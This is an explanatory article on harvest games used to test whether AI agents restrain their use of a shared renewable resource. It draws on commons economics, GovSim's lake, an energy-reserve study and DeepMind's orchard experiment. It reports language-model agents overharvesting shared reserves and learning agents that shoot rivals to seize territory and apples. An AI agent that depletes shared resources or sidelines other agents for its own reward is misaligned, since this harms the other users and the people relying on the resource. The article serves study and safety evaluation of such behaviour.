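# Harvest games: testing cooperation among AI agents with a resource that can run out

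## What is a harvest game, and why use one to test AI agents?

In a harvest game, several players draw on one renewable resource, such as a fish stock or an orchard. Each player gains by taking more, but the resource shrinks or dies if together they take too much. Social scientists have run such games with human volunteers since the 1980s. AI researchers now run them with software agents to see whether the agents limit what they take, share, shut one another out or make rules.

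Five agents fish once a month in a lake that can hold 100 tonnes of fish. Whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tonnes, 50 remain and the lake refills, so they can take the same amount every month. For a full lake, the sustainable limit is therefore 50 tonnes, the largest total harvest that leaves the next month's stock no smaller. If one agent takes 20 tonnes instead, the lake starts the next month at 80. To bring it back to 100, the five agents have to take 20 tonnes less than usual that month, or 4 less each. The agent that took 10 extra still comes out 6 tonnes ahead, while the other four each lose 4. But if all five take 20 for that reason, they empty the lake in the first month, and each gets 20 tonnes once instead of 10 tonnes every month.

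Economists call the lake a common-pool resource: many can use it, closing it off is hard, and one user's take leaves less for the rest. As *The Drama of the Commons* (Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues, 2002) explains, a public good such as a radio broadcast lacks that last property, since any number of people can listen without using it up. The fish in the water are the stock, and the fish that grow back each month are the flow. Because the flow depends on the stock, overharvesting (taking more in a period than regrows) reduces future growth as well as the current stock. Restraint (taking less now than one could) by a single agent can't save the stock, because four agents taking 25 tonnes each will empty the lake even if the fifth takes nothing. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent does better by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. The strength of the temptation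 depends on the growth rate, the number of agents and how much they care about later months.

Two kinds of AI agent play these games. A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. It starts by acting more or less at random, without being told that fish breed. A language-model agent is a large language model that receives the state of the game in text ("the lake holds 80 tonnes") and answers with an action. It has usually had no practice at the game, but its training text contains plenty about overfishing. If a group of reinforcement-learning agents empties the lake, the reward and the training are a natural place to look for the cause. If language models empty it, researchers also have to explain why the models overfished when they can explain what overfishing is.

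### From a fishery model to a laboratory game

The economic argument predates the name "tragedy of the commons". In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, Gordon (1954) attributed overfishing to the sea yielding no economic rent, meaning no surplus over the cost of catching the fish. Each fisher considers the cost of his own effort but not the cost it imposes on others, so more boats arrive until revenue has fallen to meet cost. By then, in the standard version of the model, the fleet is putting in more effort than would give the largest sustainable catch.

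Gordon was less sure of the biology. Dietz and colleagues quote him on the belief that the fish population is "entirely unaffected by the activity of man", which he thought the evidence on spawning gave some support. Players of a harvest game don't face that doubt, because the designer writes the regrowth rule and the link between today's catch and tomorrow's stock is certain. This makes the game easier to interpret than a real fishery, but also less realistic.

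The name comes from *The Tragedy of the Commons* by the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968). Hardin pictured a pasture open to all, where every herdsman keeps adding cattle because he alone gains from each extra animal, while all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing. He concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all". Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) point out that others had made the argument before him. Hardin himself credited lectures that William Forster Lloyd gave in the 1830s, though he did not mention Gordon. But Hardin's version was the one that spread. It also fitted the policy of the time, when many governments, above all in developing countries, took forests, pastures and inshore fisheries into state ownership. According to Dietz and colleagues, the results were sometimes disastrous. The new laws made local stewardship illegal, and the governments often lacked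 the means to monitor what they now owned, so in practice anyone could take what they liked.

Hardin's conclusion depends on people being unable to talk, trust one another or make binding agreements. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades showing that real users often can. Her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009), drew on large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and forests around the world. Their findings count against the presumption that governments always protect a resource better than its users do. She did not claim that users always succeed. In Maine, fishers made strict rules for lobster but no comparable rules for groundfish such as cod, which they overharvested. After Ostrom, the interesting question was which conditions lead users to sustain a resource and which lead them to overharvest it. Experimenters can study this by varying the conditions.

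At a workshop on distributed AI (now called multi-agent systems), Turner (1993) predicted in *The Tragedy of the Commons and Distributed AI Systems* that artificial agents sharing a resource near its capacity would run into the same tragedy. He proposed studying the problem in the field's test beds, suggested conventions, privatisation and mutually agreed coercion as possible remedies, and hoped the solutions would also help with fisheries and rainforests. Turner called a commons used near its capacity simply "doomed", which Ostrom's field evidence already contradicted, but his extension of the idea to software has held up better. *Social Dilemmas in Computational Ecosystems* (1995) added that even agents built to serve a single overall goal can fall into a social dilemma, because each acts on local information that may be late or wrong.

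The games that AI researchers later copied came from researchers who worked with Ostrom. In older laboratory experiments, each participant chose how much to take each round and read the payoff from a table. Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues (2008), in *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons*, replaced the table with something close to a video game. Groups of five students steered dots around a grid of 1,000 cells, half of which held green tokens worth a cent each. An empty cell could gain a new token, with a probability proportional to the share of its neighbouring cells that held one. A cell with no tokens around it stayed empty, so if the players took every token, none grew back.

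All 33 groups collected every token on the screen in the first round, in 82 seconds on average, and then sat in front of an empty screen for another two and a half to three minutes. Each person collected about 180 tokens. By the experimenters' rule of thumb, each could have collected about 540 by taking a steady two tokens a second. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain this, since people who came back for another session played the first round the same way. Dividing the grid into five private plots, with a modest risk of a fine for trespassing, did help. Among the groups that could vote on the division, those that adopted it collected 278 tokens per person in the second round, compared with 178 in those that did not.

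In *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*, Janssen, Ostrom and two others (2010) used a smaller grid to test the effects of talking and punishing separately. A group that quickly took everything would collect little more than the 210 tokens on the screen at the start, while careful harvesting could yield 665. Groups that could neither chat nor fine one another emptied the grid in about 90 seconds. Text chat before a round raised the harvest substantially, and much of the gain lasted after the experimenters switched the chat off. Fines alone did not raise the harvest. Janssen suggests this is because a player who loses two tokens without an explanation cannot tell whether the offence was harvesting too fast, in the wrong place or too much.

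Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, working mainly at the AI company DeepMind, adapted this design for AI agents in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017). They kept the grid and the regrowth that depends on nearby units, but replaced the tokens with apples and the fines with a beam that knocks a rival out of play for 25 steps. Language-model versions such as GovSim, a test environment from 2024, mostly return to the older format in which each player gives one number per round, which suits a system that reads and writes text.

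### What a single prisoner's dilemma leaves out

The prisoner's dilemma is a much simpler test of cooperation. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both cooperated. It is also the standard simplified model of the commons problem, with restraint as cooperation and heavy extraction as defection, as Li, Liu and Tu (2026) explain in their review, *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources*. When played only once, the game is quick to run and has a single clear prediction.

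In the lake example, though, the agent chooses how many tonnes to catch instead of choosing whether to "cooperate". Whether 12 tonnes is modest or greedy depends on the stock, the regrowth rate and how much the four others catch, so the agent has to work out what a restrained catch would be. This matters especially for language models, because the prisoner's dilemma is so common in print that a model may recognise it and return the textbook answer. A choice between 9 and 12 tonnes is less recognisable.

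The damage also comes later, and it falls on everyone, including the agent that caused it. A harvest game therefore measures both how an agent weighs others and how it weighs the future, and a collapse alone doesn't show which concern was missing. A resource can collapse even without selfishness towards others. Li and colleagues note that a sole owner may find it rational to use up a resource entirely if other investments grow faster than the fish do.

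Repeating the prisoner's dilemma partly makes the future matter, because players can respond tomorrow to a defection today. But the payoff table in round fifty is the same as in round one. In a harvest game, what players take in one round affects what is available in the next. A group that overfished in March has less to divide in April, and a group that took the last token on Janssen's grid had nothing left to harvest. Players in the repeated dilemma can recover from a defection by forgiving it and cooperating again, but this can't bring back a resource that has run out.

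For AI safety, the most useful difference may be that a group can fail even when no single action looks wrong. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of one language model draw electricity from a shared reserve that regrows, with instructions only to keep their own supply running. In the scarcest condition, the agents' combined early requests averaged 1.21 times the reserve's maximum regrowth. A reviewer reading one such request would see a household that needed power that night asking for about a fifth more than an even share of that maximum. Yet within five to seven rounds the average reserve had dropped below the level at which it regrows fastest, a failure that an evaluator grading answers one at a time could not catch.

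Games with these advantages are harder to analyze. When players move around a grid in real time, the usual tools of game theory no longer provide a prediction to test, as Perolat and colleagues acknowledge. Janssen and colleagues could offer only a rule of thumb for the best strategy in their game. Versions in which each player chooses one number per round are easier to analyze mathematically, but they leave out territory and chasing.

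### Models, benchmarks and safety tests

Researchers put the results to three different uses, and evidence that is good enough for one of them can be nearly worthless for another.

Perolat and colleagues offered their agents as a model of human societies. They claimed only that the model stressed something standard game theory left out, not that it was more realistic, and they suggested that trial-and-error learning might help people sustain a commons. To support that suggestion, the agents have to behave like people, preferably for the same reasons. The time scales alone give some reason for doubt. Janssen's students played for about 15 minutes, while DeepMind's agents needed about 1,500 episodes before their apple stocks began to recover. Researchers who work with human subjects have also had to show that their results apply outside the laboratory. When critics objected that American undergraduates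 might not be representative, Juan Camilo Cárdenas ran commons experiments with villagers in remote parts of Colombia and reproduced the core findings.

An engineer who wants a better learning algorithm can use the game as a benchmark. It then only has to rank methods fairly, whether or not real fishermen would behave like the winning agents. A fair comparison gives every method the same regrowth rule and training budget, and repeats the runs enough times to rule out luck. It also tests agents on maps or with partners they did not train with, since a method can do well by fitting one map. The choice of score matters too. A method that raises the group's total while one agent collects nearly everything succeeds if the score is the total, but not if the score also requires the harvest to be shared evenly.

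A safety test is meant to show what particular AI systems would do if deployed. The agents need not resemble people, but the test situation has to resemble the one in which they would be used. The tester also has to show that any failure was avoidable, because agents that drain a reserve nobody could have sustained have done nothing wrong. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what a single decision maker choosing for all four agents would have done, and found that the reserve could have lasted. Their setting resembles real use less closely. They call it a "controlled analogue" of shared infrastructure, but the agents could neither talk nor see what the others had taken, and a real operator could lift those restrictions. One collapse under such conditions is enough to show that failure is possible, but a reserve that survives would be much weaker evidence of safety, since a change of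 wording, partners or scarcity might still cause a collapse.

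## When does it pay an agent to overharvest?

The lake with five agents follows the rules of GovSim, a test environment for language models that *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced. A game lasts at most twelve months. Each month the agents choose their catches in private and fish at the same time, and then everyone sees what each agent took. If the stock falls below 5 tonnes, it never recovers.

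Five agents that take 10 tonnes each every month end the year with 120 tonnes each. If they take 15 each instead, they remove 75 tonnes in the first month, and the remaining 25 grow to 50. In the second month they try to take 75 again, but only 50 are left, so each gets 10 and the lake is empty. Each ends the year with 25 tonnes, only 5 more than if they had emptied the lake at once. This is easy to predict, so why would an agent take more than 10?

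### What a saved tonne is worth

If an agent leaves one more tonne in the water, that tonne will grow to two by next month, but the agent will have no special claim to them. If the five agents split the next stock equally, the agent that saved the tonne gets 0.4 tonnes back and the other four get 1.6 between them. The saver is therefore 0.6 tonnes worse off than if it had harvested the tonne, even though the group as a whole gains.

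In general, a saved tonne returns g/N to the agent that saved it, where g is the growth factor and N is the number of agents. The agent gains by saving only if g is larger than N. If the fish double each month, a sole owner gets back two tonnes for each tonne saved, so it gains by waiting. When Perolat and colleagues let one agent harvest alone, it learned a nearly ideal, sustainable route. Two agents sharing the lake would break even on a saved tonne. With five agents, the fish would have to multiply more than fivefold in a month for saving to be worthwhile. If the agents also care less about later months, the return shrinks to δg/N, where the discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value of a tonne next month relative to a tonne now.

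Hardin's argument about the herdsman makes the same point in terms of damage. Li and colleagues quantify it for a group of N agents, where each bears only 1/N of the damage it does, so the temptation to overharvest grows with the size of the group. The lake's upper limit adds to this temptation. If the others are already leaving 50 tonnes or more, saving an extra tonne adds nothing to next month's stock, because the lake will be full anyway.

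### A known last month

The figure of 2/5 depends on the agents splitting the next stock equally. An equal split isn't obvious, but it can result when the agents know which month is last. In month twelve, a fish left in the water is worth nothing to any agent, so each asks for as much as it can get. If the lake is divided equally when all the agents ask for more than there is, each gets a fifth of whatever month twelve begins with.

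In month eleven, each agent knows that the lake will be empty after month twelve, so a tonne it saves will return exactly 2/5 of a tonne, and none of them saves anything. Month eleven is then effectively the last month, so the same reasoning applies to month ten, then to month nine, and so on back to the first. This reasoning, called backward induction, predicts that the agents will empty the lake in the first month and take 20 tonnes each, when each could have taken 120.

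The argument holds only if each agent knows when the game ends, cares only about its own tonnes, follows the reasoning through twelve steps and expects the other four to do the same. An agent's best plan depends on what it expects the others to do. Suppose it believes that they will take 10 tonnes a month until December and only then grab. Its best plan is to take 10 a month through October and all 60 tonnes that remain in November, for a total of 160. Grabbing in January would be a bad mistake. So a group that harvests carefully and then empties the lake near the end may be reasoning about the deadline. A collapse in the first month is harder to interpret, because it could result from perfect backward induction or from agents that never thought about regrowth.

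### No known last month

If nobody knows when the game will end, there is no last month to reason back from. Suppose that each agent takes 10 tonnes as long as everyone else does, and that after any overharvest the others empty the lake the next month. An agent that wants to break the arrangement should do it thoroughly. The other four take their 40 tonnes, it takes the remaining 60, and the fishery is finished. The alternative is 10 tonnes a month for ever, which is worth

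10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1 − δ).

This is at least 60 when δ is at least 5/6, or about 0.83. Taking only a little too much doesn't help. An agent that takes 11 tonnes leaves 98 tonnes in the lake, which the others empty next month. Its share of that is 19.6 tonnes, so it collects about 31 tonnes in all.

The threshold of 5/6 also follows from the general condition in the review by Li and colleagues, under which cooperation can last if the discount factor δ is at least (T − R)/(T − P). Here T is the payoff from breaking the arrangement (60), R is the payoff from keeping it (10) and P is what is left afterwards (0). For N agents sharing this lake, the threshold is N/(N + 1), so two agents need a discount factor of 2/3, twenty need about 0.95 and two hundred need 0.995. A discount factor can also represent uncertainty about whether the game will continue. An agent that values all months equally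 but expects a one-in-six chance each month that the game will stop makes the same comparison as one with δ = 5/6.

The 5/6 comes from a worked example, not a published result about GovSim. The example assumes that an agent cares only about tonnes, that the others take their usual 10 in the month it overharvests, that everyone notices, and that the others then carry out their threat. The result depends heavily on the last assumption. If the others instead share the work of repairing the lake, an agent gains by taking 10 extra tonnes once, whatever its discount factor. To judge whether restraint was in an agent's interest, an evaluator therefore needs to know both how patient the agent is and how its partners react to overharvesting.

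Patience doesn't guarantee restraint either. If the other four agents ask for everything, the fifth can't save anything by holding back, so emptying the lake at once remains an equilibrium (no agent gains by changing only its own behaviour) at every discount factor. Perolat and colleagues write that taking more is "typically dominant" over restraint (better whatever the others do). That is true of a single round, but in an open-ended game patient agents have at least two equilibria, one good and one terrible, and the theory doesn't determine which they will reach.

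The threat to retaliate forever after one breach is crude. Li and colleagues point out that agents who act on it can mistake a bad season for cheating and ruin a commons that nobody abused. This can't happen in the lake example, because the lake's growth is certain and the catches are public. In the commons game of *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), by contrast, each player learns only how many players cooperated in the previous round. A drop in that number can set off a collective collapse, but it doesn't show who stopped cooperating.

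### Growth curves and the best sustainable harvest

Real fish don't double every month until the lake is suddenly full. The usual model is logistic growth, which Dasgupta, Mitra and Sorger (2016), in *Harvesting the Commons*, write as

G(X) = rX(1 − X/K).

X is the stock, K is the most the habitat can support, and r is the growth rate when the stock is small. A small stock produces few young, and in a crowded one few young survive because the fish compete for food and space. Regrowth is zero at X = 0 and X = K, and largest at X = K/2, where it equals rK/4. This is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest harvest that the fishers can repeat indefinitely. With K = 100 tonnes and r = 1 per month, the maximum sustainable yield is 25 tonnes a month, taken from a stock of 50 tonnes.

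The lake's rule is a rougher version of the same curve. If the agents leave 30 tonnes, 30 grow back, but if they leave 80, only 20 do, because there is no room for more. Regrowth peaks at 50 tonnes when they leave 50.

The sustainable limit differs from the maximum sustainable yield because it depends on how much is in the lake now. For this lake, the limit is always half the current stock. If the agents have let the stock fall to 40 tonnes, they can take 20 a month forever without exceeding the limit, but the lake will never recover. They would do better to stop fishing for a month, let the stock reach 80, and take 30 the month after, which would let the lake fill up again. They would catch 10 tonnes less over those two months, then 30 tonnes more every month from then on. An agent that only stays within the limit can therefore miss most of the harvest the lake could provide.

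### The social planner and open access

A researcher needs a benchmark to call a harvest excessive. One is the social planner, an imaginary single decision maker who chooses every agent's catch to maximise the group's total. In the twelve-month lake, a planner who counts all months equally takes 50 tonnes a month for eleven months and then the full 100 in the last, because there is no later harvest to save fish for. The total is 650 tonnes, or 130 per agent. The other benchmark is open access, in which each agent maximises its own total and nobody regulates use. With a known end, the calculation above gives a group total of 100 tonnes, all caught in the first month.

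A planner who maximises the total doesn't care who gets it, so 50 tonnes a month for one agent is as good as 10 for each of the five. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) uses a benchmark that treats agents equally, the Kantian equilibrium, which it takes from the economist John Roemer. Each agent chooses the action that it would want all of them to choose. If the agents are identical, this is the same as having one decision maker pick a single action for everybody. When all five save a tonne, each gets two tonnes back, rather than the 2/5 of a tonne that an agent gets back from saving alone. But partners who don't reason this way can exploit an agent that does.

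In Gordon's fishery, new boats keep arriving until no profit is left. This is a harsher form of open access because the number of users isn't fixed. In the standard model, fish are cheaper to catch when they are plentiful. Suppose the logistic stock has K = 100 and r = 1, and boats break even when 20 tonnes are left. Boats will enter until the stock falls to 20 tonnes, where the catch is 16 tonnes a month. A planner who wants the largest profit, and doesn't discount the future, would keep 60 tonnes in the water and catch 24 a month. That is one tonne less than the maximum sustainable yield, but each tonne costs less to catch.

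In the GovSim lake, fish don't get harder to catch as the stock shrinks, so an agent lacks a reason to slow down that a real boat owner may have. *Cooperation in the Commons with Unobservable Actions* notes that theorists often leave out the growing difficulty of harvesting a shrinking stock because this simplifies the mathematics, but that it matters in a wide range of real commons.

### Overfishing without collapse

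Economists have studied what self-interested users do when they take the future into account. Most start from the model in *The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980), in which two countries share a fish stock. Each country chooses its catch every period to maximise its own benefit over time, knowing that the other is doing the same. Amir and Nannerup (2000) work the model out in full in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*.

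If the countries leave y in the sea, the next stock is y to the power α, with α between 0 and 1, in units that make the unfished stock equal to 1. The benefit of a catch is its logarithm, so each extra tonne adds less benefit than the one before. A planner acting for both countries would leave a fraction αδ of the stock each period, while the two rivals leave only αδ/(2 − αδ). With α = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the planner takes 55% of the stock each period and the rivals take 71%. The fish survive in both cases, but the stock settles at 45% of its unfished level under the planner and 29% under the rivals. The rivals' catch per period ends up about 17% smaller than the planner's, which leaves them permanently worse off.

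Two assumptions protect the fish. A small stock recovers very fast: with α = 0.5, a stock cut to 1% of its natural size is back at 10% one period later. And the logarithm makes a catch of zero infinitely bad, so neither country would ever empty the sea. Amir and Nannerup relax the first assumption and let the stock grow by a constant factor, with no upper limit. If whatever the two countries leave doubles, a planner preserves the stock when the discount factor is above 1/2, but the rivals do so only when it is above 2/3. Between those values they slowly destroy a stock that it would have been in their joint interest to keep. (The paper prints the two equations for the stock in each other's place; these thresholds follow from its harvest rules.)

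For five users, the same calculation gives a threshold of 5/6, the same number as for the lake, although this model involves no threats. In *Extinction in common property resource models*, Mitra and Sorger (2014) prove a similar condition for another such game, in which the resource survives only if its growth rate exceeds a threshold that depends on the number of players and their impatience.

The rivals overfish for the same reason that saving was unattractive in the lake. Each country knows that if it leaves more fish, the other will see a larger stock and catch more. Amir and Nannerup remove that reaction by having both countries commit at the start to a full schedule of catches that doesn't depend on later stock levels. Each country can then catch the fish it saves, because the other's plan is already fixed. Although each still pursues only its own interest, their combined choices exactly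 match the planner's. Amir and Nannerup suggest that a regulator could ask fishers for binding plans instead of assigning quotas, but the result requires a predictable stock and users who affect one another only through that stock.

More information can make things worse. Countries that see the current stock but not past catches do worse than countries that see nothing after the start. Countries that also remember past catches can do better again, because they can threaten each other. *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* (Cave, 1987) gives conditions under which such threats let them reach the optimum. The designer of a harvest game therefore partly determines how hard the dilemma is by choosing what the agents can see.

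Dutta and Sundaram (1993), in *The Tragedy of the Commons?*, studied a wider family of games that includes Levhari and Mirman's, again with users who respond only to the current stock. They found that self-interest need not lead to overexploitation. In one of their examples, the users harvest too little and leave a larger stock than a planner would. But the outcome is always inefficient, because some other plan would give the users more. A surviving resource is therefore weak evidence of cooperation. Five agents that each take 2 tonnes a month keep the lake full all year and finish with 24 tonnes each, one tonne less than each agent in the group that destroyed the lake in two months.

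"Always" holds only within that family of models. Dasgupta and colleagues add a cost for each unit harvested, so that people eventually stop wanting more even if the supply is unlimited. If the total amount people want is within the maximum sustainable yield, users of an unmanaged commons harvest at the best rate for the group without any rules. In the lake, this would mean five agents with no use for more than 8 tonnes a month. If the total exceeds the yield, the users destroy the resource in finite time even though they would all prefer to keep it. Most harvest games for AI agents make the second case likely, because the score rises with every apple or tonne.

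Patience also matters less in their model than in the discount-factor calculation. They argue that short-sightedness should not be used to explain ruin as long as the resource grows faster than people discount the future. Their population is so large that no single person's catch matters, so even a very patient person gains nothing by holding back. The lake's threshold of N/(N + 1) is consistent with this, since it approaches 1 as the group grows. But patience can matter a great deal in small groups. For the four agents sharing the energy reserve, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even self-interested users would sustain it at a discount factor of 0.95.

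### Measuring what happened

A harvest game produces a long record of who took what and when, which researchers summarise with a few measures. Perolat and colleagues introduced four for their apple game, and Piatti and colleagues adapted two of them and added others. In the formulas below, N is the number of agents, T the number of periods, Rᵢ the total that agent i collects, and f(t) the sustainable limit in period t, with f(0) = 50 tonnes for the full lake. The last three columns apply each formula to twelve-month games in which every agent tries to take 10, 15 and 2 tonnes a month respectively.

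| Measure | Formula | 10 each | 15 each | 2 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency (Perolat and colleagues) | Σ Rᵢ / T | 50 | 10.4 | 10 |
| Efficiency (Piatti and colleagues) | 1 − max(0, T·f(0) − Σ Rᵢ) / (T·f(0)) | 100% | 20.8% | 20% |
| Equality | 1 − Gini index | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sustainability | average over agents of the mean period in which an agent collects anything | 6.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| Peace | (N·T − periods that agents spend knocked out) / T | 5 | 5 | 5 |
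| Survival time | last month that begins with more than 5 tonnes | 12 | 2 | 12 |
| Survival rate | runs with survival time 12 / all runs | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Over-usage | harvests above the limit / (N × survival time) | 0% | 0% or 100% | 0% |

The Gini index adds up the differences between all pairs of agents and divides by the total:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ).

If one of five agents takes the whole 50 tonnes every month, the lake survives and efficiency is 100%. Only the equality score shows that the other four agents got nothing. That score is 0.2 rather than 0 because the Gini index can't exceed 0.8 with five agents. Peace is the average number of agents still in play in the apple game, and it means little in the lake game, where agents can't knock each other out.

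The last two columns show that efficiency and survival time can disagree sharply. The group that emptied the lake in two months scored slightly higher on efficiency than the group that kept it full all year, but it failed on survival time, where the careful group was perfect. Both measures are valid, since the careful group avoided a catastrophe but gave up four-fifths of what it could safely have taken. Sustainability is also limited, because it records when agents collect something but not how much. That makes little difference when every reward is one apple, but in the lake, taking 2 tonnes a month gets the same score as taking 10.

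The table gives two values for over-usage because the formula, as Piatti and colleagues print it, compares each agent's catch with the limit for the whole group. Under a literal reading, five agents taking 15 tonnes each never overuse the lake, because no single catch exceeds the group's limit of 50 tonnes in the first month or 25 in the second. If each catch is instead compared with an equal share of the limit, 10 tonnes in the first month and 5 in the second, all their harvests count as excessive.

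The efficiency measure is also capped at 600 tonnes, although the planner's total is 650. A group that fishes carefully for eleven months and then empties the lake in December therefore gets the maximum score for efficiency and survival, as does a group that holds back to the end. Over-usage, measured against equal shares, would show the difference, but only as 5 excessive harvests out of 60.

Papers also use the same term for different quantities. Piatti and colleagues use "total gain" for one agent's harvest, while *Theory of Scene* (2026), which uses the same lake, uses it for the whole group's. Perfect restraint therefore scores 120 in the first and 600 in the second. *Theory of Scene* also reports survival as the percentage of the twelve rounds that the resource lasts. If the lake collapses after six rounds in every run, survival is 50% in *Theory of Scene*, but the survival rate in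 GovSim is zero.

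## What do learning agents do when nobody teaches them restraint?

Theory doesn't settle how an open-ended harvest game will end. In 2017, Perolat and colleagues tested how agents that learn by trial and error would play one. They put twelve agents in an orchard and rewarded each one only for the apples it picked itself. The agents couldn't talk to each other.

### The orchard and the learners

The orchard is a grid, and an agent picks an apple by stepping onto its cell. At every step, each empty apple cell may grow a new apple, with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two cells.

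| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if nothing else changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps |

Apples regrow fastest when a patch is somewhere between full and nearly bare, as in the logistic curve for fish, because a full patch has no empty cells to fill and a nearly bare one fills very slowly. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, after which the orchard resets. If an agent takes the last apple in a patch, nothing grows there for the rest of the episode.

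An agent sees 20 cells ahead and 10 to either side. It sees itself as blue and all its rivals as red, so it can't tell them apart. It can step in four directions, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a beam five cells wide that removes any agent in its path from the game for 25 steps. Neither agent loses reward directly from a hit, but the shooter loses time aiming and the target misses apples it could have picked.

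Each agent learns separately by deep Q-learning. A small neural network takes the agent's current view o and estimates Q(o, a), the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it now takes action a. After each step, the agent compares that estimate with

r + γ · max Q(o′, b),

where r is the reward it just received, o′ is its new view, and the maximum is over all the actions b it could take next. It then adjusts the network to shrink the difference. The discount factor γ is 0.99 per step, so an apple 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of an apple now. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes acts at random. The share of random actions falls from 100% to 10% over the course of training.

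The network receives only the current view, so an agent can't remember which rival stripped a patch earlier. This rules out the kind of threat that could sustain fishing in the lake.

The agent that harvested alone learned its nearly ideal route on a small map, where an agent moving at random sometimes picks every apple. It therefore had to learn some restraint, and it did so with the same learning method the group used. Trial and error can teach an agent about regrowth when the agent itself gets the apples it leaves.

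### Plenty, collapse and recovery

For roughly the first 900 episodes, the group's total harvest was close to the highest it would ever reach because its members were bad at picking apples. They wandered about and took whatever they bumped into, which left plenty to regrow. The agents gradually learned to head for the densest patches and to stop firing the beam, which brought them nothing.

Around episode 900, the stock began to collapse. Each agent picked as fast as it could, and patches had no time to recover. At the worst point, the orchard was bare about 500 steps into the episode, and the agents collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. The group collected less because every agent had become more skilled at picking, but an engineer who looked only at the falling rewards might have concluded that the learning algorithm was broken.

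The number 900 probably has no wider meaning. The algorithm makes the agents act at random early in training, and their skill grows while that randomness fades. Perolat and colleagues attribute the collapse to skill, but a different schedule for the random actions could well make the collapse happen earlier or later.

The harvest began to recover around episode 1,500. The agents had learned that when apples are scarce, shooting a rival removes it and leaves more for the shooter. With further training, they began shooting while apples were still plentiful. The measure of peace fell steadily, while total harvest and sustainability rose to slightly above their starting levels.

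More conflict helped the orchard because an agent that is out of play can't pick apples. An agent hit 20 times in an episode misses 500 of the 1,000 steps. If that happened to all twelve, the orchard would have to support only six harvesters on average. The beam differs from the fines in the human experiments by Janssen, Ostrom and their co-authors, where a fined player lost tokens but could keep collecting at the same speed. In those experiments, fines alone did not raise the harvest.

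Perolat and colleagues also trained a group without the beam. Its final sustainability was considerably lower, and the agents often used up the orchard before the episode ended. This is good evidence that the beam caused the recovery, since the two experiments were otherwise similar. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from having fewer agents harvesting and how much from agents avoiding one another. Removing agents at random for the same number of steps would have helped separate the two effects, but the paper has no such control.

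Even after the recovery, which took thousands of episodes, the group collected only slightly more than it had at the start, when the agents wandered at random. Nobody calculated what a social planner could have harvested on this map, so we don't know how close the group came to the best possible result.

### Territories and walls

In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire the beam. That agent learned to drive the others out of one part of the map and harvest that part sustainably. The other eleven stripped most of the rest of the map. The armed agent moved over a smaller area than they did and collected more apples.

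The return on saving explains the difference. In the lake it was g/N, where N is the number of agents sharing what grows back. An agent that can keep everyone else away reduces N to 1 within its territory, so it gets the apples it leaves. The eleven unarmed agents still shared the rest of the orchard, where another agent was likely to take anything one of them left.

To see whether territories would also form when everyone had the beam, Perolat and colleagues built four maps with an orchard in each of several regions:

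- Walls surround each region, with a single entrance.
- The walls are the same, but the apples in one region stand closer together and so regrow faster.
- Each region has two additional entrances.
- There are no inner walls.

Harvests were more unequal on the maps where an agent could block a single entrance. The first agent to learn how to guard a region could take most of the apples for a long time. The researchers followed the agent that did best in the first 1,000 episodes through the rest of training. Its lead eventually disappeared where the regions were equally good, but the other agents never caught up where one region was richer. On the maps with more entrances or no walls, learning first gave no lasting advantage.

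All twelve agents had the same abilities and the same algorithm, so the inequality came from which agents happened to learn first and from the shape of the map. The group's total does not show this inequality.

### Reading the Schelling diagram

To examine whether every agent should use the beam if it saves the orchard, Perolat and colleagues drew a Schelling diagram. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced this kind of chart for choices between two options, where each person's payoff depends on how many others choose each one. Perolat and colleagues took learned policies that used the beam and others that didn't, and simulated groups with different mixes of the two. The horizontal axis shows the number of agents that don't shoot, and three lines show the average harvest of shooters, non-shooters, and all agents.

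An agent deciding whether to shoot should hold the behaviour of the other eleven fixed and compare the first two lines at that point. With policies from episode 3,000, the shooters' line is higher everywhere, so shooting is dominant, meaning that an agent collects more by shooting whatever the others do. If all twelve reason this way, the group ends up at the game's equilibrium, at the left edge of the diagram, where nobody abstains.

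The line for the whole group peaks elsewhere, with seven agents not shooting and five shooting. NIPS (2017), the conference that accepted the paper, published its peer reviews, and one reviewer thought the peak looked closer to six. Either way, the group does worse when everyone shoots than when about half do.

The slopes show how one agent's choice affects the rest. With policies from episode 500, both lines fall as more agents stop shooting, so each extra non-shooter leaves everyone else with less, presumably because more agents stay in play to pick apples. With policies from episode 3,000, once more than five agents abstain, another non-shooter raises the shooters' harvest and lowers that of the other non-shooters. A likely reason is that the shooters face fewer beams and can keep their territory, while the non-shooters crowd into what remains.

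The beam therefore eased one social dilemma but created another. Agents that used to pick too many apples now shoot one another too often, and none of them gains by stopping. The best mix is also unfair, because the seven agents that don't shoot collect less than the five that do.

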